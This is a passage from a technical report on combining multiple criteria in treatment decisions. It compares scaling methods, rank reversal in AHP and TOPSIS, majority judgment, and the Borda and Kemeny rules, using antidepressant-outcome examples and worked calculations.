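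(wᵢ / rᵢ) ÷ (wⱼ / rⱼ)

units on criterion j. It is therefore impossible to say whether remission should have twice the weight of nausea without knowing both ranges. Likewise, the exchange rates behind PETRUSHKA's weights of one third each depend on how the tool scales its predictions.

### How a dominated alternative can change the winner

Many methods set the range from the alternatives in the list. *Min-max scaling*, for example, gives the worst score on each criterion a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. The table shows the results of this scaling with two equally weighted criteria, first for alternatives A, B and C, and then with D added.

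| Alternative | Original scores | Scaled, without D | Total | Scaled, with D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 40 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00, 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 50, 52 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50, 0.87 | 0.68 |
| C | 40, 60 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.50 |
| D | 45, 0 | – | – | 0.25, 0.00 | 0.13 |

Without D, B leads A by 0.55 to 0.50. Adding D puts A ahead of B by 0.83 to 0.68, even though both A and B dominate D.

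D changes the result because it widens the range of the second criterion from 20 points to 60. Without D, one point on the first criterion is worth one point on the second, so B's 12-point lead on the second outweighs A's 10-point lead on the first. With D, one point on the first criterion is worth three on the second, so A's lead is worth 30 points, even though nobody on the panel decided to change the relative value of the two criteria.

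Min-max scaling gives the same result whatever units each criterion uses, so it does not require comparability. By Sen's theorem, it must then violate one of the other conditions, and in this example it violates independence. If D is in the list from the start with scores of 45 and 40, B wins by 0.55 to 0.50. If D's second score then falls to 0, A wins, although the scores of A and B have not changed (own calculation).

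### Rank reversal

*Rank reversal* is a change in the order of existing alternatives when another is added or removed. It was a major source of dispute over the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), one of the most widely used multicriteria methods. AHP users compare alternatives in pairs, judging, for instance, that one is three times as good as another. The method turns these judgements into scores, which in its original version add up to 1 on each criterion.

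Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, trace the study of rank reversal to Belton and Gear, who showed that adding a dominated or nearly identical alternative could change the order of the others. This can happen with A, B and C. If their AHP scores are proportional to the original scores, B leads A by 0.338 to 0.332. Adding a fourth alternative with scores of 5 and 50 puts A ahead by 0.293 to 0.290, although B dominates the new alternative (own calculations). The new alternative takes a large share of the second criterion's total, which reduces B's advantage on that criterion.

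Saaty and Vargas defended AHP by arguing that a new alternative may legitimately change the context of a decision. This is reasonable if the panel learns something from it, such as how bad a side effect can be. But the panel should then revise its exchange rate deliberately. Here, the arithmetic changes it automatically.

Saaty and Vargas also proposed dividing each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the total. A dominated alternative cannot raise the best score, so adding one can no longer cause a reversal, but adding an undominated alternative still can. For example, B leads A by 0.85 to 0.83 at first, but A leads B by 0.67 to 0.63 once a new alternative that scores 10 and 120 is added (own calculations).

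Mazurek and Calvo found another kind of reversal in a NASA procedure for ranking features of a planned space station. Astronauts compared the features in pairs, and the procedure turned each preference into a ratio of 2 to 1. For the first six features, AHP's usual calculation ranked trash removal above a room table. With the same judgements and a ratio of 6 to 1, it ranked the table above trash removal. The numbers assigned to qualitative judgements can therefore affect the result even when nobody has a reason to choose one number over another.

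TOPSIS, the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, has a similar problem. It combines the best score on each criterion into an imaginary ideal alternative, and the worst into an imaginary worst one. It then ranks each real alternative by its distance from the worst, divided by the sum of its distances from the worst and the ideal. In the example above, TOPSIS puts A just ahead of C, 0.503 to 0.497. Adding D reverses their order, with C ahead by 0.77 to 0.69, while B stays first (own calculations).

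These problems also appear in published analyses. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) reproduced 27 published combinations of method and data. In four of them, comparing the alternatives two at a time produced a cycle. *Addressing Methodological Sensitivity in MCDM with a Systematic Pipeline Approach* (2025) cites studies in which the choice of scaling method affected 20% to 40% of final rankings.

### Fixing the scales in advance

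The standard defence is to fix the ends of each scale without regard to which alternatives are listed. *PEJWAK* (2026) proves for its own scoring method that fixed weights and fixed ranges make each alternative's score independent of the others. A weighted sum has the same property. If both scales in the example run from 0 to 100, B leads A by 0.51 to 0.50 with or without D.

Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026) point out in *TOPSIS-RAD* that people often don't know the possible range in advance. If a new alternative falls outside the range they assumed, they must discard the alternative or change the scale and risk another reversal. With a weighted sum of straight-line values, they can avoid this dilemma by changing the weights along with the ranges. When D triples the range of the second criterion, that criterion's weight should rise from ½ to ¾. B then still leads A by 0.775 to 0.75 (own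 calculation). Changing the weights does not fully protect TOPSIS, because a new ideal or worst point also changes the distances.

Costa and colleagues instead ask the decision-maker for a minimum acceptable level and a desired level on each criterion. Their method removes alternatives that fall below a minimum before it scales the rest. A minimum of 20 on the second criterion, for example, would remove D. The method gives no extra credit above the desired level, which is a drawback if patients would notice the difference.

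Multiplying the scores also prevents reversals. A's two scores multiply to 2,400, B's to 2,600 and D's to 0, so B ranks above A whichever other alternatives are in the list. Changing the units of one criterion multiplies every product by the same number, so the order does not change. Ranking by product therefore satisfies Arrow's conditions without comparable units, as long as the scores are positive and on ratio scales.

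But multiplying still involves a value judgement, because it treats equal percentage changes as equally important. The result can also depend on how the panel describes an outcome. If 1% of patients on one drug and 2% on another have a side effect, the second drug's rate is twice as high, but the proportions without the side effect, 99% and 98%, are almost the same.

### Grades and majority judgment

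Another approach is to use grades such as excellent, good, fair and poor. Grades are easier to give than exact scores and carry more information than rankings. For example, two drugs that rank first and second on tolerability may be excellent and good, or fair and poor.

Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, propose *majority judgment*, which ranks alternatives by their median grade. If two medians are equal, the rule compares the grades nearest the median and works outwards. The grades must form a common language, so that "good" means the same thing to every judge. This makes levels comparable but not units, because judges don't have to say whether the step from fair to good is as large as that from good to excellent.

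According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranking by median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of judges is odd. Each alternative's median depends only on its own grades, so the rule satisfies independence, and sorting by medians cannot produce a cycle. If every judge gives A a higher grade than B, A's median is also higher. No judge is a dictator, because the others can outvote any single judge.

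Averages of numerical grades can also satisfy these conditions, so the conditions are not a reason to prefer medians. Balinski and Laraki favour the median because it limits how much a judge can gain by exaggerating. That concern doesn't apply to criteria, but *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) gives a similar argument for them. The median limits the effect of errors, whereas a single wrong grade always changes an average.

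Boyer-Kassem applies majority judgment to the choice between the astronomical theories of Ptolemy and Copernicus. Ptolemy's theory gets "good" for accuracy, "good" for consistency with the physics of the time and "fair" for simplicity. Copernicus's gets "good", "bad" and "very good" on the same criteria. Both theories have a median grade of "good", and Ptolemy's wins the tie-break because its other two grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's theory wins.

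A panel also has to decide whether to combine each member's grades first or the grades on each criterion first. In another of Boyer-Kassem's examples, three scientists grade a theory on three criteria. The first gives good, good, fair; the second good, fair, fair; and the third fair, good, fair. If the panel uses medians, the theory's overall grade is fair when it combines each scientist's grades first, but good when it starts with each criterion. A panel should therefore choose the order before it sees the grades.

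### When thresholds differ

Morreau, in *Grading in Groups* (2016), argues that grades avoid the impossibility only if the people combining them know enough about where each judge sets the thresholds between grades. In his example, two job candidates take two tests. Jack gets a B on both, while Jill gets a B and a D, so Jack looks better. But one examiner gives a B for 60%, and the other requires 85% and may give a D for anything up to 65%. Jack's marks could therefore be 63% and 88%, and Jill's 89% and 64%, which would give Jill the higher average.

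Morreau calls a grading rule *sound* if its ranking is certain to match the one the judges' exact opinions would give. He proves that no rule satisfying Arrow's conditions for grades is sound if the people combining the grades know nothing about the thresholds. They can then learn only rankings from the grades, so Arrow's problem returns.

Written definitions may not be enough to give judges a common scale. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno (2021), in *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations*, studied a student competition in which 63 judges scored papers using written guidelines. One judge gave a paper 4.5 out of 10 for its contribution and ranked it first among the papers they had read. Another gave the same paper 6 and ranked it second. The judges read different sets of papers, so this does not prove they used different scales, but Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno found such discrepancies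 throughout the data.

Morreau's objection is less serious if one panel sets all the thresholds, for example by defining "good" as a response in at least half of patients. It applies fully if a cardiologist grades heart risks and a psychiatrist grades symptom relief, each by a private standard.

Even when the thresholds are known, their values can determine which treatment wins. In the antidepressant example, suppose a panel calls a SUCRA score of at least 0.75 excellent. Low-dose SARI is then excellent on all five outcomes and Hypericum on four, so low-dose SARI wins the tie-break. If the threshold is 0.82 instead, low-dose SARI is excellent on only one outcome and Hypericum on three, so Hypericum wins (own calculations).

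### Overlapping criteria

Weights can also mislead when two criteria count the same event, as the two loss-to-follow-up outcomes do in the antidepressant example. Let E be the percentage who leave because of adverse events and O the percentage who leave for other reasons. If total loss has weight w₁ and loss due to adverse events has weight w₂, their combined contribution to the harm is

w₁(E + O) + w₂E = (w₁ + w₂)E + w₁O

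With equal weights, a patient who leaves because of adverse events therefore counts twice as much as one who leaves for another reason.

This may be what the panel wants, since leaving because of side effects may be worse than leaving to move house. If so, it is clearer to use E and O as separate criteria and choose their weights directly. Response and remission overlap similarly. A patient who achieves both counts under both weights, which makes sense if remission adds a benefit beyond response.

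Borda's rule has no explicit weights in which the overlap would be visible, but dropping loss to follow-up due to adverse events still changes the result. Hypericum and low-dose SARI were tied, and low-dose SARI now leads 27 to 24. We can't tell from the rankings alone what would happen with O as a criterion, because calculating O requires the numbers of patients.

Evrenoglou and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.44 between treatment effects on adverse events and on loss to follow-up due to adverse events. This correlation does not measure how much the two outcomes overlap. Their model uses such correlations to estimate the effects, but this does not remove double counting, because they still give each outcome a weight of one fifth when they combine the results.

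Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna recommend averaging only indicators with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.8. That advice suits an index meant to measure one underlying thing, such as a country's level of skills. In a treatment choice, remission and nausea both matter to the patient even if they are uncorrelated, so a panel should instead check whether the trials' outcome definitions overlap.

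## What are the arguments for Borda and for Kemeny?

A panel that has only rankings, or does not trust its scores, must use a rule that fails one of Arrow's conditions. Borda's and Kemeny's rules both fail independence, so the choice between them depends on their other properties. The two rules give different results on the nine-criterion profile below.

| Number of criteria | Ranking |
|---|---|
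| 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |
| 2 | B, A, C |

A beats B by 5 criteria to 4 and C by 5 to 4, so A is the Condorcet winner, and Kemeny's rule gives the ranking ABC. The Borda counts are 10 for A, 11 for B and 6 for C, so Borda's rule chooses B. (These and the other calculations on this profile are the report's own.)

A supporter of Kemeny's rule would say that more criteria favour A than B, and that B wins under Borda's rule only because C is in the list. Without C, Borda's rule chooses A too.

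Donald Saari, the best-known modern defender of Borda's rule, would answer by examining the rankings that produce the majorities. Six of the nine criteria form two copies of Condorcet's cycle (ABC, BCA and CAB). Across those six, each alternative comes first twice, second twice and last twice, so they give no reason to prefer any of the three. The other three criteria rank the alternatives ABC, BAC and BAC, and B beats A on two of them. A's majority over B therefore comes entirely from the six criteria that together amount to a tie.

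Borda's rule gives each alternative six points from the two cycles, so they cancel. Pairwise comparison misses the tie because it looks at A and B alone, where the same six criteria favour A by 4 to 2. With three alternatives, the split is exact. For A over B, B over C and C over A, the margin is

m(x, y) = ⅔ × (B(x) − B(y)) + t

where B(x) is the Borda count of x and t is the average of the three margins. In the example, B's one-point lead contributes −⅔ to A's margin over B and the cyclic term t contributes 1⅔, which leaves A ahead by 1. Borda's rule uses the first term and ignores the second.

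Opposite rankings such as ABC and CBA cancel under both rules, so the dispute is only about cycles. Kemeny's supporters can reasonably reply that the six criteria tie only while C is in the list, and that a panel choosing between A and B may not see why C should determine whether those criteria count.

### Young's axioms for Borda's rule

In 1974 Peyton Young proved that Borda's is the only rule for choosing winners, with ties allowed, that has four properties. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers*, restate them for complete rankings. For winners and criteria, they are:

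- *Neutrality*: swapping the names of two alternatives on every criterion swaps them in the result. If A wins under ABC, ABC and BCA, then B must win under BAC, BAC and ACB. (This is weaker than Morreau's condition of the same name.)
- *Faithfulness*: if there is only one criterion, its top alternative wins.
- *Consistency*: if two separate groups of criteria have any winners in common, those are exactly the winners for the two groups together. If the benefit outcomes choose A and the harm outcomes leave A and B tied, all the outcomes together choose A.
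- *Cancellation*: if every pair of alternatives ties by majority, all the alternatives tie. ABC and CBA are the simplest case.

Consistency and cancellation together imply that the winners depend only on the margins. Suppose profiles P and Q have the same margins, and let R be Q with every ranking reversed. Every pair ties in Q and R combined, so adding them to P leaves the winners of P unchanged. Every pair also ties in P and R combined, so adding those to Q leaves the winners of Q unchanged. Both additions give the same combined profile, so P and Q must have the same winners.

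Neutrality then makes Condorcet's cycle a three-way tie, so by consistency, adding it to other criteria can't change the winner. Removing such cycles leaves only the Borda counts. The axioms therefore lead to the same conclusion as Saari's argument.

This argument does not require transitive criteria. In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, Nitzan and Rubinstein derive Borda's rule from neutrality, consistency, cancellation and monotonicity, while allowing the comparisons within a single criterion to form a cycle.

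### Letting the places between two alternatives count

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends Borda's rule by weakening Arrow's condition, which the rule violates. The weaker condition allows the overall order of x and y to depend on how each voter orders them and how many alternatives each voter ranks between them.

In one of Maskin's examples, 45% of voters rank three candidates in the order xzy and 55% rank them yxz. Borda's rule puts x first, with 145 points per hundred voters against 110 for y. If the first group moves z to last place, y wins by 155 to 145. Arrow's condition forbids this change of winner because no voter has reordered x and y, but Maskin's condition allows it because the first group no longer ranks z between them.

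His reason is that ranking z between x and y is evidence of a wider gap between them. If an outsider knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the three candidates, the expected difference between x and y is larger when z separates them. If three scores are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap is ½ between the highest and the lowest but ¼ between neighbours (own calculation).

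Maskin proves that Borda's rule is the only one that meets this weakened condition and six others. The rule must handle every profile, treat all voters alike, treat all alternatives alike, respond positively when an alternative rises in voters' rankings, and change continuously with the share of voters holding each ranking. The sixth condition is that if several groups separately arrive at the same strict ranking, its top alternative must stay on top when the groups merge.

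His proof needs a continuum of voters, far more than five outcomes, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite numbers of voters. They add an axiom that keeps the rule from being too sensitive to small changes in preferences. The result also needs the condition on merging groups. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy the weakened independence condition and treat voters and candidates alike, yet are far from Borda's.

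Kemeny's rule fails even the weakened condition. In Young's 60-voter example, it gives the ranking BCA. If the 18 voters who put C first move it to last, the rule gives ABC. A now ranks above B, although no voter has changed the order of these two or the number of alternatives between them (own calculation).

For treatments, Maskin's argument is strongest when only the rankings are known. A panel with scores can see the gaps between treatments directly, and may find that the number of places separating them is misleading, as it was for Hypericum and low-dose SARI. Maskin's example also shows a drawback of Borda's rule, which chooses x even though 55% of the voters rank y first.

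### Young and Levenglick's axioms for Kemeny's rule

Young and Levenglick (1977) prove in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* that, with three or more alternatives, no rule for choosing winners can be consistent and also always choose the Condorcet winner.

The nine-criterion profile shows why, at least for rules that treat all criteria alike and all alternatives alike. Such a rule must give a three-way tie on the two cycles. B is the Condorcet winner on the other three criteria, so the rule must choose B there. Consistency then requires it to choose B on all nine criteria, but A is the Condorcet winner on all nine.

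Young and Levenglick avoid the conflict by applying consistency to whole rankings instead of winners. They consider rules that return one ranking or several tied ones, and show that Kemeny's is the only one with these three properties:

- *Neutrality*, as before.
- *Consistency for rankings*: if two groups of criteria have any resulting rankings in common, those are exactly the rankings for the two groups together. If the benefit outcomes and the harm outcomes both give ABC, so must all the outcomes together.
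- *The Condorcet property*: if a majority puts x above y, no resulting ranking has y immediately above x. If the two tie and are neighbours in a resulting ranking, swapping them gives another. A majority for A over B therefore rules out BAC and CBA but not BCA, where C separates the two.

Kemeny's rule returns a tie between ABC, BCA and CAB on the two cycles in the nine-criterion profile, and BAC on the other three criteria. These results have no ranking in common, so consistency does not restrict the result for the merged groups, and the rule can give ABC. A cycle thus supports three of the six possible rankings under Kemeny's rule and none under Borda's.

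Under the weaker form of consistency, an alternative can come first in each of two groups of criteria but not when the groups are combined. Suppose ten criteria rank the alternatives ABC three times, BCA four times and CAB three times, and another five rank them BAC three times and ABC twice. Kemeny's rule gives BCA for the first group and BAC for the second, so B comes first in both. On all fifteen criteria, A beats B and C by 8 to 7 each, and the rule gives ABC (own calculations). If the first group were benefit outcomes and the second harm outcomes, a panel would struggle to explain why it chose A when B came first on both benefits and harms. This cannot happen under Borda's rule.

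Goto and Nakada study two of the rules that combine Borda counts with Condorcet's principle. Baldwin's rule removes the alternative with the lowest count, recounts and repeats, while Nanson's removes every alternative whose count is average or lower. A Condorcet winner always survives, because it wins more than half of the criteria against each opponent and so has an above-average count. In the antidepressant example, Nanson's rule removes everything except Hypericum and low-dose SARI in the first round, and low-dose SARI then wins by 3 to 2 (own calculation). However, Young and Levenglick's theorem implies that neither rule is consistent in its choice of winner.

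### Losing an alternative

Kemeny's rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives but satisfies a weaker form of it. If all alternatives are removed except some that are consecutive in a Kemeny ranking, those that remain keep their order. A better order for them would also have improved the full ranking, because reordering consecutive alternatives does not change how they compare with any others. Young argued that no other plausible rule has this property.

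This property is useful when the winner turns out to be unavailable, because the rest of the ranking still stands. It does not cover alternatives removed from the middle of the ranking. In the separate analyses of the antidepressant data, removing Hypericum, low-dose SARI and placebo leaves the other five classes in the same order, but removing SNRI, SSRI and TCA, which rank between rMAO-A and NaSSa, reverses the order of those two.

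Borda's rule has no such protection, even when the alternative in last place leaves. Peter Fishburn gave an example that fits these seven rankings:

| Number of criteria | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | C, B, A, D |
| 2 | B, A, D, C |
| 2 | A, D, C, B |

The Borda scores are 13 for A, 12 for B, 11 for C and 6 for D. D comes last, and A is ahead of it on every criterion. Without D, the scores are 6 for A, 7 for B and 8 for C, so the order of the other three is reversed. Kemeny's rule gives CBAD with D and CBA without it (own calculation).

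### Adding near-copies

Suppose a new alternative is so similar to x that every criterion ranks it immediately below x. This can happen when analysts split a drug class into individual drugs or list two doses separately.

Under Borda's rule, each near-copy of x gives x one point on every criterion, but gives any other alternative y a point only on the criteria that rank y above x. Each near-copy therefore increases x's lead over y by n(x, y), the number of criteria that rank x above y. If n(x, y) is at least one, enough near-copies will put x ahead of y.

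In the antidepressant example, Hypericum and low-dose SARI tie for first place, and adding a near-copy of either one makes it the sole winner. Hypericum wins by 36 points to 34 if a second, slightly worse preparation of it is added, and low-dose SARI wins by 36 to 33 if a second version of it is added instead (own calculations). The result therefore depends on how finely the analysts divided the classes, which is unrelated to how well either treatment works.

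Under Kemeny's rule, adding near-copies of an alternative cannot displace a Condorcet winner. If low-dose SARI is the Condorcet winner, it beats Hypericum. It also beats every near-copy of Hypericum by at least as much, so it stays first.

A cycle removes this protection, so Kemeny's rule is not immune to near-copies, though it is much safer than Borda's. Suppose 13 criteria rank three alternatives ABC four times, BCA five times and CAB four times. A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 5 and C beats A by 5. Kemeny's rule reverses A's win, which has the smallest margin, and gives BCA. Now suppose a near-copy of A joins the list and also beats B by 3. Keeping B first would mean reversing two wins with a combined margin of 6. Reversing B's win over C means overriding a margin of only 5, so C now comes first and B last (own calculation).

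### How far apart can the two rules be?

Saari and Vincent Merlin showed in 2000 that the two rules never contradict each other completely. Borda's rule never ranks the top alternative of a Kemeny ranking below the bottom one, and Kemeny's rule never ranks the Borda winner below the Borda loser.

The first half is easy to check. If the top alternative in a Kemeny ranking had a below-average Borda count, it would lose more comparisons than it won across all its opponents. Moving it to the bottom would reduce the number of disagreements, but a Kemeny ranking already has the fewest possible. The same reasoning shows that the bottom alternative cannot have an above-average Borda count.

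The two rules can still give very different results. Suppose seven criteria rank four alternatives as follows: two CABD, two CBAD, two ABDC and one BADC. C beats each of the others by 4 to 3, so Kemeny's rule puts it first and gives the ranking CABD. Borda's rule puts C third, because the counts are 14 for A, 13 for B, 12 for C and 3 for D (own calculation). C comes last on three of the seven criteria, and a panel might well prefer a treatment that is never worse than third, such as A.

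Saari and Merlin were impressed by how stable Kemeny rankings are when alternatives drop out, but they thought the reason was worrying. The rule uses only pairwise counts, so it discards the information that every criterion supplied a transitive ranking. This objection needs qualifying, because Borda counts can also be computed from those pairwise counts. The two rules start from the same information and differ in how they treat its cyclic part.

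### Which answer is most likely to be right?

Condorcet also argued for majorities by treating voting as a way to discover the truth. Suppose the alternatives have one true order, and each criterion orders each pair correctly with the same probability p > ½, with all errors independent. If a criterion's pairwise comparisons form a cycle, all of them are drawn again until they form a ranking.

Let N be the total number of pairwise comparisons and K(r) the number that disagree with a ranking r. If r is the true order, the probability of the observed profile is proportional to

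p^(N − K(r)) × (1 − p)^K(r) = p^N × φ^K(r), where φ = (1 − p)/p

For every p above ½, φ is below 1, so each extra disagreement makes the profile less probable. The most likely true order is therefore the one with the fewest disagreements, which is the Kemeny ranking.

In the antidepressant example, swapping low-dose SARI and Hypericum at the top of the Kemeny ranking adds one disagreement, so the swapped order is φ times as likely as the Kemeny order. With p = 0.6, φ is ⅔, so the evidence for the Kemeny order over the swapped one is weak (own calculation).

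A panel that needs one treatment should look for the alternative most likely to be the best, which is not always the one at the top of the most likely order. Young's *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988) makes this point against Condorcet and notes that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best alternative.

The nine-criterion profile is such a case. The table gives the probabilities when all six orders are equally likely beforehand.

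| | p = 0.55 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The true order is ABC | 29% | 61% |
| A is the best | 40% | 62% |
| B is the best | 44% | 37% |
| C is the best | 16% | 1% |

ABC is the most likely order in both columns. But with p = 0.55, B is more likely than A to be the best, because two fairly plausible orders, BAC and BCA, put it first. Most of A's probability of being the best comes from ABC. The only other order that puts A first is ACB, which is less likely because seven of the nine criteria rank B above C. A and B are equally likely to be the best when p is about 0.594.

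Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012) prove in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* that the most likely best alternative is always a Borda winner when p is close enough to ½. The probability that x is best is proportional to the sum of φ^K(r) over all rankings r that put x first. When φ = 1 − ε with ε small, each term is approximately 1 − εK(r), so the winner is the alternative for which the rankings that put it first have the fewest disagreements on average.

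Pairs that do not include x appear in each order equally often, so they add the same amount whichever alternative is x. Pairs that include x always have x on top, so they add one disagreement each time a criterion ranks another alternative above x. The fewer of these disagreements there are, the higher x's Borda count.

The proof may apply only when p is very close to 1/2, but Borda's rule also did well in simulations. With ten alternatives, ten voters and p = 0.55, the set of alternatives with the highest Borda counts included the true best more often than the sets chosen by Kemeny's rule and the other rules Procaccia and colleagues tried. Borda's rule was almost as good as the best possible method. Its advantage was smaller at p = 0.6.

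For p close to 1, the most likely best alternative is the top of a Kemeny ranking. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, credit this result to Procaccia and colleagues. They explain that Young's calculation for this case appears to be flawed. He meant to assume a true ranking but used formulas that allow the true pairwise comparisons to form a cycle.

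The number of criteria matters as well as their accuracy. If every criterion in the nine-criterion profile appeared twice, A would overtake B at about p = 0.548 instead of p = 0.594. Borda's advantage in finding the best alternative is therefore greatest when the criteria are few and noisy.

### Are outcomes noisy readings of one order?

Some sets of criteria fit this model reasonably well. For example, three depression scales that measure the same patients' symptoms should rank treatments in the same order, apart from error. Early response and early remission also come close to measuring the same quality.

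Benefit and harm are different outcomes, so a treatment can rank differently on each even when both are measured without error. TCA, for example, ranks fourth on early response and last on adverse events. If error caused this disagreement, it would shrink as the evidence grew. Instead, more trials would make both rankings more precise without making them agree.

The antidepressant data give a rough test of whether all the criteria can have the same probability p of ranking a pair of treatments correctly. If they do, and their errors are independent, two criteria disagree on a pair with probability of about 2p(1 − p), which is never more than ½. Early response and early remission disagree on 3 of the 28 pairs, which corresponds to a p of about 0.94. Early response and adverse events disagree on 15 of the 28, slightly more than two random rankings would on average, so no single value of p fits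 both results (own calculations).

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful too, because the outcomes come from the same trials and often the same patients. So is the assumption of a constant p, because a large difference between two treatments is easier to detect than a small one. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* shows that when p varies, the most likely order may not be the Kemeny ranking and may not even put the Condorcet winner first.

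Elkind and Shah change the model in a way that seems better suited to several criteria. They allow the true comparisons to form a cycle, since comparing alternatives on several qualities can produce one, and call an alternative the best only if it truly beats every other. The alternative most likely to be best is still a Borda winner when p is near ½. When p is near 1, it is the alternative whose defeats have the smallest total margin. But each criterion in their model is still a noisy copy of one set of true comparisons, so the difficulty with benefit and harm remains.

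A more modest response is to use several rankings instead of one. Clémençon and Irurozki argue that one Kemeny ranking is too crude a summary when the rankings differ widely. They group the rankings by whether one chosen alternative is above another, and give each group its own Kemeny ranking.

In the antidepressant example, the two benefit outcomes differ from the other three in whether TCA ranks above placebo. Using one Kemeny ranking for each group leaves a total of 15 disagreements, against 31 with a single ranking for all five outcomes (own calculation). The two rankings describe the data much better, but the panel must still weigh benefit against harm.

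The statistical argument therefore supports using these rules to pool several measures of one outcome, not to combine different outcomes. Even for pooling, a meta-analysis of the measurements themselves will usually be better, because it also uses the effect sizes.

### Weights that express importance

Giuseppe Munda defends Kemeny's rule on other grounds. He writes about composite indicators, which combine many measures into one index, such as a sustainability score for countries. Most use a weighted average, so economic growth can make up for any amount of environmental damage, which Munda thinks is often undesirable.

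He also thinks it misrepresents what the designers mean by their weights. They usually want a weight to show how important a criterion is, whatever its units, not to set an exchange rate between criteria. Munda argues that weights can have this meaning only if the rule ignores the size of each advantage. Kemeny's rule ignores it, because a criterion's weight is the number of votes it counts for in each comparison, whereas Borda's rule treats the number of places between two alternatives as a measure of intensity.

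Kemeny's rule also suits an index because it is less prone to rank reversals than Borda's rule and satisfies consistency for rankings, which helps designers who combine the indicators within each dimension and then combine the dimensions. Munda adds that no weight should exceed 50%, so that no criterion becomes dictatorial. He accepts that cycles are likely when there are many indicators, and regards Kemeny's rule as the least arbitrary way to deal with them.

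Munda's distinction between importance and exchange rates is useful, but Kemeny's rule doesn't prevent the compensation that he objects to. Suppose four criteria have equal weight, and one country is slightly ahead of another on income, exports and employment but has lost most of its drinking water. Kemeny's rule ranks that country higher because it is ahead on three of the four criteria, and the rule ignores the size of each difference.

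The same problem arises with treatments. A drug that is slightly better on three outcomes would rank above one that is far better on a fourth, safety. Neither Borda's rule nor Kemeny's provides a minimum standard for safety or an explicit exchange rate between safety and the other outcomes, so a panel that wants to rule this out needs to add one.

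## Is it easier to pick one best alternative than to rank them all?

A panel that will recommend one treatment has little use for the order of the treatments in sixth and seventh place. However, when there are three or more alternatives, rules that only pick a winner face limits similar to those Arrow's theorem places on rules that produce complete rankings. Other theorems establish these limits, which don't apply when there are only two alternatives.

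### Two alternatives

Picking the better of two alternatives is the same task as ranking them, and simple majority does it well. May's theorem, introduced earlier, also has a version that allows ties. As List states it, the rule must still treat voters equally and alternatives equally, but it must also be *positively responsive*, which means that an alternative never does worse by gaining support and that any gain breaks a tie in its favour.

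Suppose three of five outcomes favour A and two favour B, but a rule picks B. Because the rule treats the outcomes alike and the alternatives alike, it must reject whichever alternative leads 3 to 2. If one outcome now switches from A to B, B takes the lead and therefore loses, although it has gained support. Declaring a tie at 3 to 2 doesn't help, because B's added support should then break the tie in its favour, while equal treatment requires another tie.

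Without the tie-breaking part of the condition, other rules become possible, and Grossi shows that they are all quota rules. A quota rule picks an alternative only if a fixed number of criteria, such as four out of five, favour it, and otherwise declares a tie.

A panel may have good reasons to reject May's conditions. It might favor an established drug, much as a court presumes innocence, and replace it only if a new one is better on four out of five outcomes. It might also give some outcomes more weight than others.

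### Three or more alternatives

The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem of 1977 concerns rules that pick exactly one winner from every profile of rankings without ties. It uses two conditions:

- *Unanimity*: an alternative that comes first on every criterion wins.
- *Monotonicity*: if x wins, and the rankings then change so that every alternative a criterion ranked below x is still below x on that criterion, x still wins.

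*A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) states that, with at least three alternatives, a rule meets both conditions if and only if it is dictatorial. A dictatorial rule here is one that always picks the top alternative on one particular criterion.

This monotonicity is stronger than the usual requirement that moving the winner up must not make it lose, because it also lets the losing alternatives change places with one another. Suppose a rule picks A from Condorcet's cycle, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. If B then drops just below C wherever it was above C, the rankings become ACB, CBA and CAB. A is still above every alternative it was above before, so monotonicity requires it to keep winning. But C is now first on two of the three criteria, so majority rule picks C. The same argument works if the rule picks B or C from the cycle. Majority rule therefore cannot be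 monotonic in this sense, however it resolves the cycle.

The theorem is best known as a step towards the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which is about voters who misreport their rankings to get a better result. Misreporting is not a concern when the rankings come from outcomes instead of voters, but a new trial can change those rankings. A panel would like its recommendation to stay the same after any new evidence that leaves the chosen drug at least as well placed against every rival.

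Borda's rule doesn't guarantee this in the antidepressant example. If the panel breaks the tie for first place in favour of low-dose SARI, and SNRI then falls on early remission as discussed earlier, Hypericum wins. If the panel instead chooses Hypericum, and placebo then falls just below low-dose SARI on loss to follow-up due to adverse events, low-dose SARI wins by 32 to 31 (own calculation). In both cases, the treatment originally chosen has not fallen relative to any other treatment on any criterion.

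The theorem depends on requiring exactly one winner. A rule that lists every undominated alternative meets both conditions, if "wins" means being on the list, and has no dictatorial criterion, but it gives the panel a shortlist instead of a single alternative.

### Asking for less than a ranking

Another approach still compares alternatives overall in pairs but doesn't require the comparisons to form a full ranking. To choose, a panel needs only an alternative that no other beats. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, recall that for a finite number of alternatives, ruling out cycles is necessary and sufficient to guarantee such an alternative.

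The table shows what three demands provide and what follows when the rule also satisfies Arrow's other conditions apart from non-dictatorship.

| Demand on the overall comparison | What the panel gets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A complete, transitive ranking | An order of all the alternatives | One dictatorial criterion |
| Only "beats" must be transitive | A choice that does not depend on how the panel divides the list | An oligarchy of criteria |
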